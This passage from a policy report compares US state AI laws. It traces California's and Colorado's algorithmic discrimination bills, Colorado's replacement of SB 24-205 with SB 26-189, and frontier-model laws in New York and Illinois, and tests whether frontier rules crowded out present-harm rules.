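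SB 1119 also requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to undergo independent child safety audits, and it lets children sue if they suffer actual harm. California therefore enacted several present-harm rules in the first full year after it adopted a frontier law.

| Year | Frontier rules | General rules on automated decisions | Rules on workplace decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
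| 2024 | SB 1047 passed, then vetoed | AB 2930 shelved | None reached the governor |
| 2025 | SB 53 signed | AB 1018 postponed | SB 7 passed, then vetoed |
| 2026 | SB 813, on assessing AI safety risks, signed | AB 1018 revived, no Senate vote recorded | SB 947 signed |

If frontier rules had displaced present-harm rules, present-harm bills should have done best in 2024, when the frontier bill failed. But the broad present-harm bill failed that year too, and the best year for workplace rules was 2026, when Newsom also signed SB 813.

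By then, the same legislators were writing both kinds of bill. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 947 and SB 813, the second of which sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess the risks of large AI models. Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1018 and AB 1405, a companion to SB 813 that creates a registry of AI auditors, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, 2026). Both of McNerney's bills were signed, so carrying a frontier bill did not stop him from passing a present-harm one.

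Bauer-Kahan's audit registry became law, while her AB 1018 stalled. The bills' different requirements are enough to explain this, since the registry's review system is voluntary and AB 1018 would have imposed duties on employers and landlords across the state. She may also have put more effort into the bill with better prospects. AB 1018 faced competition from SB 947, the unions' own bill, which offered the workplace protection they wanted without the fight over housing, health care and government services.

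### Rules from the agencies

Two California agencies have already written rules on automated decisions under older statutes, separate from the workplace law. In 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) finalised regulations on automated decision-making under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The Civil Rights Council's regulations on AI in employment took effect on 1 October that year. According to MultiState's *California Writes the Playbook for AI Regulation*, they forbid employers to use AI to discriminate against applicants or employees on protected grounds, and clarify how existing anti-discrimination law applies to AI. Federal agencies were withdrawing their guidance on the same subject in 2025.

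The agencies did not need a floor vote or the governor's signature, so a legislative fight over frontier models could do little to slow them. Years earlier, legislators had settled the underlying questions, such as which groups the law protects.

But agency rules may have weakened the case for a statute. In July 2024, CPPA staff told the agency's board in a memo that AB 2930 had "significant overlap" with existing California law (CPPA, 2024). OCBC made a similar complaint about AB 1018 two years later. An undecided senator could reasonably have asked why the state needed a bill that businesses hated when its regulators were already writing rules. Nobody has shown that this cost Bauer-Kahan votes, but it is at least as plausible as displacement by SB 1047 or SB 53. If it did, the rules that displaced her bills were also aimed at present harms.

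The substitutes leave gaps. If the retailer from the earlier example used its CV-ranking tool in California, a rejected applicant could rely on the Civil Rights Council's regulations, but not on SB 947, which covers people who already have a job. A tenant whose landlord uses a screening program has to rely on the privacy rules, which apply only to businesses covered by the Consumer Privacy Act and so exclude many small ones. The Act does not cover government agencies at all, so neither set of regulations helps someone wrongly denied a benefit by a county's software. AB 1018 still covered access to government benefits in its final, reduced form.

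## Why was Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law repealed before it took effect?

In 2024 Colorado enacted SB 24-205, the kind of law that California's legislature could not pass. It required companies to protect people from discrimination when AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Business groups opposed it from the start, and the governor signed it reluctantly. By 2026 a lawsuit and a hostile federal government had made the law hard for its sponsor to defend, and the legislature replaced it with a weaker one, SB 26-189. The final text of SB 24-205 contained no frontier rules, so a discrimination law can fail even when it isn't combined with them.

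### What SB 24-205 required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), as signed by Governor Jared Polis, depended on two definitions. A consequential decision was one that significantly affected whether, or on what terms, a person got education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A high-risk system was any AI system that made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in it, meaning that its output helped make the decision and could change the result. Spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters did not count unless a company used them in that way.

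If the retailer in the earlier example had ranked job applicants in Colorado, the law would have worked as follows:

1. The retailer and the software company would both have had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.
2. The software company would have had to tell the retailer what kinds of data it had trained the tool on, how it had tested for discrimination, and what the tool's limitations were.
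3. The retailer would have had to run a risk management programme and assess the tool's impact every year, and again within 90 days of any substantial change. The assessment had to analyse the risk of discrimination and describe what the retailer had done about it.
4. Before the decision, the retailer would have had to tell applicants that it was using the tool and what the tool was for.
5. A rejected applicant would have received the main reasons, including how far the tool had contributed and where its data came from. The applicant could then have corrected wrong data and appealed, with a human reviewer if technically feasible.
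6. If either company had discovered that the tool had discriminated, it would have had to inform the attorney general within 90 days.

A company that met the law's specific requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut this with evidence. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it but could still sue under older discrimination law. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the programme and the assessments if they did not train the system on their own data and met some other conditions. Insurers and banks that already followed comparable rules counted as compliant.

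The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination covered unlawful "impact" as well as unlawful treatment, which made it similar to the disparate-impact doctrine that President Trump later told federal agencies to stop using.

### The model rules that dropped out of the bill

As introduced on 10 April 2024 by Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, the bill addressed present harms but also regulated general-purpose AI models. According to the Colorado General Assembly's copy of that version, developers of these models would have had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that built on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties resemble those the EU puts on every developer of general-purpose models. They were not frontier rules in the full sense, because the bill set no compute threshold and required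 no tests for catastrophic risk.

A committee amendment of 24 April, the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024), still referred to general-purpose models. On 2 May the Senate adopted Rodriguez's Senate Floor Amendment (2024), which replaced the entire text of his bill. The Colorado General Assembly's next printed version no longer defined such models.

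Individuals gained some protections and lost others during the same four weeks. The first version gave people notice that a company was using AI on them, and the signed law added rights to reasons, correction and appeal. But the signed law no longer covered criminal justice decisions or let local district attorneys enforce it, and its start date had moved from July 2025 to October 2025 and then to February 2026.

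Rodriguez told the Senate on 3 May that the bill had begun with a much broader scope and that its core was high-risk discrimination. When he had to shrink the bill, he kept the present-harm rules and dropped the model rules, which is the opposite of model rules crowding out present-harm rules. There is no sign that he gave up the model rules in exchange for the new rights.

### The governor's reservations

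The Senate passed the bill by 23 votes to 11 on 3 May, and the House passed it by 41 to 22 on 8 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Rodriguez had written it with James Maroney, a state senator in Connecticut, who was sponsoring a matching bill there. They hoped identical laws would give other states a model. But Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, said he would veto his state's bill, which then failed. Rodriguez had to drop his bill or let Colorado act alone.

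He went ahead, although the Polis administration had urged him to set up a task force instead. Polis had been an internet entrepreneur in the 1990s, and he signed the bill "with reservations" on 17 May. In The Sum & Substance's *With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, his signing letter makes three main complaints:

- The law created a "complex compliance regime" for developers and deployers.
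- It could hold back an industry that was important to the state.
- State-by-state rules could reduce innovation and competition, so he would have preferred a federal law.

The governor asked the legislature to revise the law before it took effect. The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill had too few guardrails.

Richards (2024), of the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote that the signing statement "sounded more like a veto". On 13 June, less than a month after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez himself published a joint letter promising to change the law (State of Colorado, 2024). They wrote that local businesses feared high costs from a broad definition of AI and from having to make disclosures before anything had gone wrong. They proposed to narrow the definition, to put the burden on developers rather than on small companies using their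 software, and to let the attorney general investigate after the fact. They also suggested that the right of appeal should mean a right to complain to the attorney general.

### Two years of attempted revision

The legislature had created a task force, which made recommendations. In April 2025 Rodriguez said his draft amendments covered 90% of what the governor wanted, according to Colorado Politics (2025), but technology developers and civil rights groups still disagreed. No revision passed in the regular session.

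Legislators tried again in a special session that August but agreed only on a delay. SB 25B-004 moved the start of the duties from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). A second group of companies, advocates and other organisations then worked with a professional facilitator on a replacement.

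In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case. xAI claimed, among other things, that the law was unconstitutionally vague. Courts can strike down a law for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires, or if it gives officials too much freedom to decide whom to punish.

xAI had an arguable claim based on the law's text, but not an obviously winning one. The first version of the bill had covered systems that a company specifically developed and marketed for consequential decisions. The enacted version covered any system that, once deployed, played a substantial part in such a decision, so a general chatbot could become high-risk because of how a customer used it. However, the developer's duty of care extended only to intended and contracted uses, "reasonable care" is a familiar standard from negligence law, and the attorney general could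 have clarified the requirements through rules.

xAI did not need to win its lawsuit to halt enforcement. Kiowa County Press' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* reports that Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement, while Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April. Both accounts can be true if the order put Weiser's agreement into effect, in which case the order would be little evidence of what the judge thought of xAI's argument.

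The legislature then moved quickly. SB 26-189 was introduced on 1 May, passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May, and was signed on 14 May (FastDemocracy, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

### Did the 2024 law ever take effect?

SB 24-205 did not take effect in practice, although some accounts say it did in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes the new law as replacing SB 24-205 before the older law's effective date, and no company had to comply under threat of enforcement.

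The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the old text and replaces it in the same section, most of which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Read literally, the 2024 duties therefore remained law after 30 June. But only the attorney general could enforce them, and Weiser had confirmed that he would not do so that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. As a result, neither law helped a Colorado applicant whom a biased program rejected in September 2026.

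### What the new law kept and dropped

SB 26-189 regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. The main changes are these:

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management programme | Required | Dropped |
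| Impact assessments | Every year and after substantial changes | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | Dropped |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Required unless obvious | Dropped as a general duty |
| Information from developer to deployer | Uses, data, limitations, tests and measures against discrimination | Kept, without the tests and measures against discrimination |
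| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution, types and sources of data | Description of the decision and the system's role within 30 days; details of the data on request |
| Correction of wrong data | Required | Kept |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, as far as commercially reasonable |
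| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |
| Start | February 2026, later June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The largest loss is the duties that would have applied before anyone was harmed. The 2024 law would have required the retailer to look for bias in its hiring tool, whereas the 2026 law lets it buy the tool, post a notice and wait for complaints. An explanation of one decision is a poor substitute for an impact assessment, which can draw on data about many applicants.

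Some of the new law's provisions are stronger than the old one's. It defines human review more strictly, as review by a trained person who has the authority to overrule the system, considers the available evidence and does not simply accept the output. Both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's discrimination laws for decisions the technology influences, and courts must divide the fault between them. Contract clauses that shift a company's liability for its own discriminatory acts to its business partner are void, so a software company can no longer sell a biased hiring tool and rely on the contract to make the employer pay for everything. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

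The law also contains more exceptions. Most of it does not apply to medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees, or to health care organisations covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA, except when those organisations make employment decisions. Lenders can meet the notice duties with notices that federal credit law already requires, if those contain the necessary information. Legal services are no longer on the list of consequential decisions.

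Even in this form, Colorado's law goes further than California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, whose requirements start on the same day. DLA Piper notes that the California regulations apply only when technology substantially replaces human decision-making, while Colorado's law applies when it materially influences the decision. Colorado also covers insurance and public benefits, and requires developers to document their products. California gives people a right to opt out, which Colorado does not, although California companies can avoid providing it by offering an appeal to a human.

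### The rules still to be settled

The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. The rules must specify what a company has to disclose after an adverse decision and how the rights to correction and human review work. The attorney general may also define more precisely when technology "materially influences" a decision. The process requires public notice, written comments and at least one hearing, with consumer advocates, developers, deployers and sector regulators taking part.

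A company might claim that the law does not apply because a recruiter who glances at a ranking makes the decision alone. The statute counts ranking and scoring as ways of influencing a decision but excludes incidental and trivial uses, and the rules could put a quick glance in either category. Companies are also likely to dispute how much review is "commercially reasonable". A retailer that receives 10,000 applications for one job could argue that it can afford almost none.

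The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. That is very little for writing and enforcing rules that cover seven sectors. No final text of the rules has been found so far, which leaves companies little time to prepare.

### Who opposed the 2024 law, and why

A week after the signing, sixteen organisations sent Polis a joint letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). The signatories ranged well beyond AI companies. They included the technology groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress, the American Financial Services Association, advertisers, payment companies and the Colorado Hospital Association. They gave several reasons for their opposition:

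- The bill had gone through the legislature in less than four weeks, and Colorado businesses often had to watch amendments in Connecticut to learn what would change in their own state.
- Because Connecticut's bill had failed, Colorado would be an outlier and companies might invest elsewhere.
- The attorney general's broad power to write rules added uncertainty.
- Existing laws on discrimination, employment and defamation already protected people, whatever technology a company used.

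These objections are about cost, uncertainty and competition with other states. The letter does not mention frontier models, catastrophic risk or any frontier bill. It calls AI policy a national discussion but does not ask for a frontier law in place of SB 24-205. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that the Consumer Technology Association also urged Polis to reject the bill.

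The politicians who replaced the law in 2026 gave similar reasons. Lisa Frizell, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that the old law had driven some technology businesses away, according to CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*. She gave no figures there. Rodriguez blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent to influence AI policy, News From The States reported. He also said the new bill responded to the Trump administration's different direction on AI, according to Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*.

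Nobody in these statements cites frontier regulation as a reason to weaken the law. The statements are a small sample of what people said in 2025 and 2026, and lobbyists may have argued differently in private. But Rodriguez had good reason to name whatever had defeated his law, and he named money and federal policy.

By the Senate hearing on 5 May 2026, support had shifted strongly toward replacing the law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) records that the ACLU of Colorado and a disability rights coalition supported the replacement, alongside the Colorado Technology Association and the hospital association that had signed the 2024 letter. Consumer Reports, two labour groups, the state Chamber of Commerce and a credit data trade group all asked for amendments. No listed witness opposed the bill outright, and the committee passed it 5–0.

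The old law was suspended and under attack in federal court, so civil liberties groups may realistically have had to choose between the weaker law and no working law at all. They did not necessarily prefer the weaker law to the old one. "Everybody lost and everybody won," Rodriguez said, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026).

### Which cause mattered most?

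The governor, the attorney general and the sponsor promised to weaken the law in June 2024, seven months before Trump took office and almost two years before xAI sued. The push to weaken it therefore began with industry opposition and the governor's doubts. These pressures were not enough to get the legislature to agree on a revision in 2025, because civil rights groups could still block one they disliked.

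The lawsuit and the federal government's position weakened the bargaining power of the 2024 law's defenders, who could no longer count on it taking effect in June if talks failed. This is an inference from the timing, but it fits Rodriguez's account.

Business won only a partial victory. SB 26-189 still requires companies that use the technology to give people notices, explanations and human review. It did not adopt the June 2024 letter's suggestions to move the burden from deployers to developers and to replace appeals to the company with complaints to the attorney general.

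### Colorado beside California

In 2024 Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a present-harm law, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier-model bill, SB 1047. Both were Democrats whose states wanted to attract technology companies. Opponents of both measures warned that they would drive away innovation and add to a patchwork of state laws. Polis made the patchwork argument himself, but Newsom accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

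| | SB 24-205, Colorado | SB 1047, California |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of rule | Present harm | Frontier |
| Governor's decision in 2024 | Signed in May, with a request for changes | Vetoed in September |
| What followed | Task force, delay, working group, lawsuit | Expert working group |
| Replacement | SB 26-189, signed in May 2026 | SB 53, signed in September 2025 |
| What the replacement left out | Reasonable care, risk programmes, impact assessments | Liability and shutdown duties |
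| What the replacement requires | Notices, explanations, correction, human review | Safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection |

In both states, legislators dropped duties that would have required companies to prevent harm and enacted duties to disclose instead. This happened to a frontier bill in one state and a discrimination law in the other, which suggests that business resistance to costly obligations matters more than competition between the two kinds of rule.

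Colorado's repeal also disproves one strong version of the crowding-out claim, that present-harm laws weaken only where frontier rules compete with them. SB 24-205 was repealed even though its model provisions had been removed before it passed. A weaker version, in which frontier bills are one obstacle among several, could still be true.

A supporter of that weaker claim could point out that Colorado passed a broad discrimination law in 2024, while California, busy with SB 1047, shelved AB 2930. The comparison cannot rule this out, but the states also differed in other ways. Rodriguez led Colorado's Senate majority, so he had more influence over its votes and calendar than Bauer-Kahan, an Assembly member, had over California's Senate. Polis was also willing to sign a bill he disliked. Either difference could explain why Colorado's law passed.

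The states also influenced each other. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised to keep Colorado's law consistent with those of other states, so the failure of a bill elsewhere made Colorado's law harder to defend. The politics of frontier-model rules could also have affected Colorado indirectly, for example if the fight over SB 1047 led technology companies to spend more on lobbying in every state. This could be tested by comparing lobbying records from before and after that fight. Separate frontier proposals in Colorado in 2025 and 2026 would also need checking.

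## Why have frontier laws fared better than discrimination laws in other US states?

Frontier laws have done better than broad laws against discrimination in automated decisions, but not better than present-harm rules in general. California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier laws, while bills resembling Colorado's discrimination law failed in Virginia, Connecticut and Texas. But states passed many more laws on chatbots and health care than on frontier models. The broad discrimination bills probably failed because they would have put costly duties on thousands of local businesses, although this explanation does not fit every case.

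### The main bills

| State and bill | Kind of rule | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| New York, S 1169 | Present harm | Notice, opt-out and appeal; independent audits; no systems that discriminate | Passed one chamber in 2025; not enacted |
| New York, A 768 / S 1962 | Present harm | Risk management and impact assessments for high-risk systems | Still only introduced in March 2026 |
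| Illinois, HB 3773 | Present harm | No AI with a discriminatory effect in employment; notice | Signed August 2024; in force since January 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier | Safety framework, transparency reports, yearly outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| Virginia, HB 2094 | Present harm | Reasonable care, impact assessments, explanation and appeal | Vetoed March 2025 |
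| Virginia, HB 999 | Present harm | No automated decisions with discriminatory results in areas such as credit and housing | Failed February 2026 |
| Connecticut, SB 2 | Present harm | At first impact assessments, governance programmes and appeals; later mostly transparency | Passed the Senate in 2025; not enacted |
| Connecticut, SB 1295 | Present harm | Impact assessments of automated decisions; rights to access and review | Enacted 2025; in force since July 2026 |
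| Connecticut, SB 5 | Present harm | Employers must report whether mass layoffs are related to AI | Enacted 2026 |
| Texas, HB 149 | Present harm, narrow | Limits mainly on government use of AI; supervised testing for companies | Enacted 2025 |

Connecticut's Senator James Maroney, who had worked with the author of Colorado's law, wrote both of his state's 2025 bills, SB 2 and SB 1295. The Senate cut SB 2 back substantially before passing it, and it never became law, according to *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a survey by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy policy nonprofit. SB 1295 succeeded by amending the state's existing privacy law, and it gave residents some of the protections originally in SB 2, including a right to correction in housing decisions.

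In 2026 Connecticut also protected whistleblowers at frontier developers. This was the only part of the California and New York frontier laws that it adopted (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*).

In Texas, the Republican representative Giovanni Capriglione first proposed a bill that borrowed from Colorado's framework. In March 2025 he replaced it with one focused mainly on the state government's own use of AI, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). The law that passed gives companies a defence if they correct a violation and otherwise follow a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

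### Does the claim hold when the laws are counted?

Gluck and colleagues counted 210 bills in 42 states in 2025 that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. About 9% passed, including some still awaiting a governor's signature. About 11% of the bills covered high-risk systems and automated decisions. Only five of these advanced beyond one chamber, and 19 never got past introduction. About 3% covered frontier or foundation models. California and New York passed theirs, while similar bills in Rhode Island, Michigan and Illinois did not pass that year.

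The next table combines those figures with later counts by Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, and with the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026). The privacy-law entries for 2026 come from Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

| Type of law | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | California, New York | Illinois, signed on 6 July; whistleblower clause in Connecticut |
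| Broad new laws on discrimination or high-risk AI | None | None; Colorado cut back its law |
| Automated decisions, through privacy law | Connecticut | Alabama, Oklahoma |
| Chatbots | 5 states | 14 laws |
| AI in health care | 4 laws | At least 6, on health insurers alone |

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots belongs in two rows of the table. Even so, there are several times as many chatbot laws as frontier laws. The figures also leave out most deepfake laws, because Gluck and colleagues excluded changes to criminal law and bills on elections. The National Conference of State Legislatures used a wider definition and counted 1,033 AI bills in 2025, about 30% of which put duties on industry. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) lists deepfakes among the subjects that states keep legislating on, and Brennen found that both parties were passing laws against intimate images made without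 consent.

Frontier laws have therefore fared better only when compared with broad discrimination laws. Even that comparison is based on few cases, since only three states have enacted frontier laws. States with many customers of large developers, such as New York, may also be unusual.

Present-harm laws now mostly address a specific product or group of people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) found 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in the year. Lawsuits over harm to children, including one by a Florida mother whose teenage son killed himself, gave legislators examples that voters could easily understand. Of the states that passed companion chatbot laws in 2026, six were under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control. Most of these laws require warnings that the chatbot is not human and measures against self-harm and sexual content involving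 minors.

These laws do little for someone rejected for a loan or a flat by a biased program. A state can pass a dozen AI laws that protect people and still leave that person with only general anti-discrimination law to rely on.

### Who would have to comply?

Frontier laws affect very few companies. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. Only a handful of models currently exceed the compute threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

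The duties are also close to what these companies already do. A developer can meet the requirement for a transparency report by including the information in a system card, which companies commonly publish with a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, and on the day the House passed it, OpenAI released a voluntary governance framework designed to fit all three state laws. OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee in April that aligned state laws could help create "a de facto national direction of travel" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

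The annual audit is the most demanding part of SB 315. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. But the auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that a developer could pass the audit and still release something risky.

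Virginia's HB 2094 would have reached far more organisations. It covered companies that used AI to make consequential decisions about people, and would have required them to manage the risk of discrimination and assess their systems' impact. Fines would have ranged from $1,000 to $10,000, according to Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) urged a veto, arguing that the bill gave small businesses no explicit relief and would expose them to compliance costs.

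Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, gave a similar reason in his *Governor's Veto* (2025), writing that the bill put "an especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups" that lack large legal departments. He also argued that existing laws already covered discrimination and privacy. This second argument is much harder to make against a frontier law, since few older statutes require a developer to assess whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

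The bill tried to reduce the burden on some industries by exempting banks and other lenders, insurers and health care organisations that other laws already regulated, according to Davis Polk (2025). The exemptions may have reduced opposition from those industries, but they lost the bill support elsewhere. Consumer Reports and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy rights, criticised them as loopholes. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) welcomed the veto because the bill would have been "almost meaningless in practice".

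Michelle Maldonado, the Democratic delegate who sponsored HB 2094, described the final text as a balance between often directly opposed positions. A broad discrimination bill has to be light enough for many industries to accept and strong enough to satisfy the groups that want it. A frontier bill can pass more easily because only a few companies need to accept it, and some of them may prefer one common standard to several.

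### Objections to this explanation

A law that covers few companies can still face strong opposition. Large developers can afford lobbyists, and each has more at stake than a typical employer, so they should find it easier to organise. California's SB 1047 would have applied to only a few developers, yet it drew an intense industry campaign and a veto. Later frontier laws passed after legislators dropped SB 1047's liability and shutdown duties. The cost of compliance therefore matters as well as the number of companies covered.

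Illinois, by contrast, easily passed a very broad AI discrimination law. HB 3773 applies, with limited exceptions, to anyone with at least one employee in the state for 20 weeks, according to Ogletree Deakins. It forbids AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment, bars the use of postal codes as a stand-in for protected characteristics, and requires notice. It does not require risk programmes or impact assessments, so a company that already obeys discrimination law has relatively little new paperwork.

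Chatbot laws also fit this pattern poorly. Washington's 2026 law lets individuals sue, and Oregon's also sets damages in the statute, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The definitions are broad enough to affect companies that do not think of themselves as chatbot developers. Businesses usually strongly oppose such provisions, yet these bills passed. Public concern about children can evidently overcome opposition that would stop a bill on hiring software.

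The evidence about motives is also limited, because Youngkin's message and the Chamber's letter give reasons that sound better in public than opposition from members. As in California and Colorado, lobbying records would allow a firmer test, but no comparison of them has been found so far. The explanation therefore rests on who the bills covered, what the duties would have cost, and what a few participants said.

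### Federal pressure

Another explanation is that President Trump discouraged states from passing AI laws. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order that threatened to withhold leftover broadband grants from states with "onerous" AI laws. Virginia stood to lose more than $800 million, according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026). Delegate Cliff Hayes, who chaired the committee handling AI bills, said none of the bills could put the money at risk.

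His committee postponed bills on companion chatbots and on insurers' use of AI until 2027. A spokesperson for the new Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger, told WHRO (2026) that her administration wanted AI bills to account for the broadband funding and for her goal of making Virginia the best state for business. Saddam Salim, the senator who wrote the insurance bill, thought colleagues were using the order as a "smoke screen". Trump's order listed child safety among the areas that federal law should leave to the states, so it may not have threatened the bill on children's chatbots.

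The order cannot explain the earlier failures, because Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 nearly nine months before it and Capriglione had already abandoned his first bill. The administration's general hostility to regulation may have influenced both men, as Pluribus News suggests, but the frontier laws faced the same hostility. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

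Brennen found no simple pattern across states. By 1 July 2026, 61% of states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control had enacted an AI law. States with new laws had been allotted an average of $742 million in broadband funding, compared with $921 million for states without them. But California was widely expected to act later in the year, and moving it into the first group would reverse the difference. Twenty-nine states had passed AI laws, down from 39 at the same point in 2025, so the order may have had an effect that these averages do not capture.

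Virginia's experience also counts against crowding out. The state had no frontier law, and Gluck and colleagues do not mention it among the states with major frontier bills in 2025, yet its broad discrimination bill failed. In 2026 legislators also weakened an AI safety proposal, SB 384. It would originally have created licences for organisations that check AI systems, but the version that passed only orders a study, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

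### Did the same people back both Illinois laws?

Illinois passed its employment-discrimination law two years before its frontier law, so the later law cannot have prevented the earlier one. Many of the same legislators supported both.

| | HB 3773, employment discrimination | SB 315, frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Senate vote | 57–0 | 52–5 |
| House vote | 106–0, then 100–15 on the Senate's version | 110–0 |
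| Sponsors | 11, all Democrats | 91, from both parties |
| Sponsors who also sponsored the other bill | 9 | 9 |

LegiScan's *IL HB3773* (2024) and *IL SB0315* (2026) list the votes and sponsors. Sponsors of both bills include Emanuel "Chris" Welch, the Speaker of the House, and Javier Cervantes, who carried HB 3773 in the Senate. In *Cervantes law will protect workers from discriminatory use of AI*, Cervantes said HB 3773 would protect people from losing their livelihood "without human interaction". The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because 59 representatives sponsored SB 315 and nearly all of them added their names on the day the House voted. It does show that supporting worker protections did not make legislators hostile to a frontier law. Welch's support matters more, because a Speaker has considerable influence over which bills get a vote.

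Secure AI, OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, but it is unclear which groups worked for HB 3773. Illinois lets organisations register their position on a bill before a committee hearing, so those records could show whether the same groups backed both bills.

Both laws changed before passing. The Senate removed HB 3773's amendments to the state's consumer fraud law, leaving a bill that covered only employment. The 15 votes against it came when the House considered the Senate's version, which revised employers' duties. That fits the idea that costs to employers create opposition, though 15 votes were far too few to stop the bill.

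SB 315 took much less legislative time. It had been idle for over a year when senators revived it in May 2026, and it passed both houses within three weeks of the first new amendment. Illinois also had a broader discrimination bill in 2025, according to MultiState's list in Pluribus News, but that bill did not become law. Nothing connects its failure to SB 315, which the legislature was not actively considering for most of that period.

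Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), would have combined duties on frontier developers with a child protection plan for large chatbot providers. It went to a committee in February 2026, and the legislature later passed SB 315, which has no chatbot provisions. Legislators may have chosen a frontier-only bill because it was easier to pass, in which case children lost a possible protection. But they may equally have wanted to handle chatbots separately.

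### New York is the hardest case to exclude

New York comes closest to the pattern expected from crowding out. In 2025 the RAISE Act passed both chambers, while S 1169, a broad bill on high-risk systems, passed only one. Both were before the legislature in the same session, so party leaders could have decided to advance one and leave the other. The bills had different authors, Assembly member Alex Bores for the RAISE Act and Senator Kristen Gonzalez for S 1169.

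S 1169 would also have imposed stricter requirements. It would have banned the use of high-risk systems that had not passed an independent audit and let people opt out and appeal. Other New York bills covered finance, health care, education, insurance and employment, including one specifically on banks' lending tools. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* still listed these bills as only introduced in March 2026. Banks and hospitals are major employers in New York, so their opposition is a plausible obstacle, but the bills' failure to advance does not show that banks or hospitals opposed them.

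The RAISE Act did not pass unchanged either. Hochul waited six months to sign it and complained that the original text would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). She and the legislature agreed to narrow it, and they reduced the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). New York's 2025 budget also included a present-harm rule, which requires companies offering AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and direct users to help.

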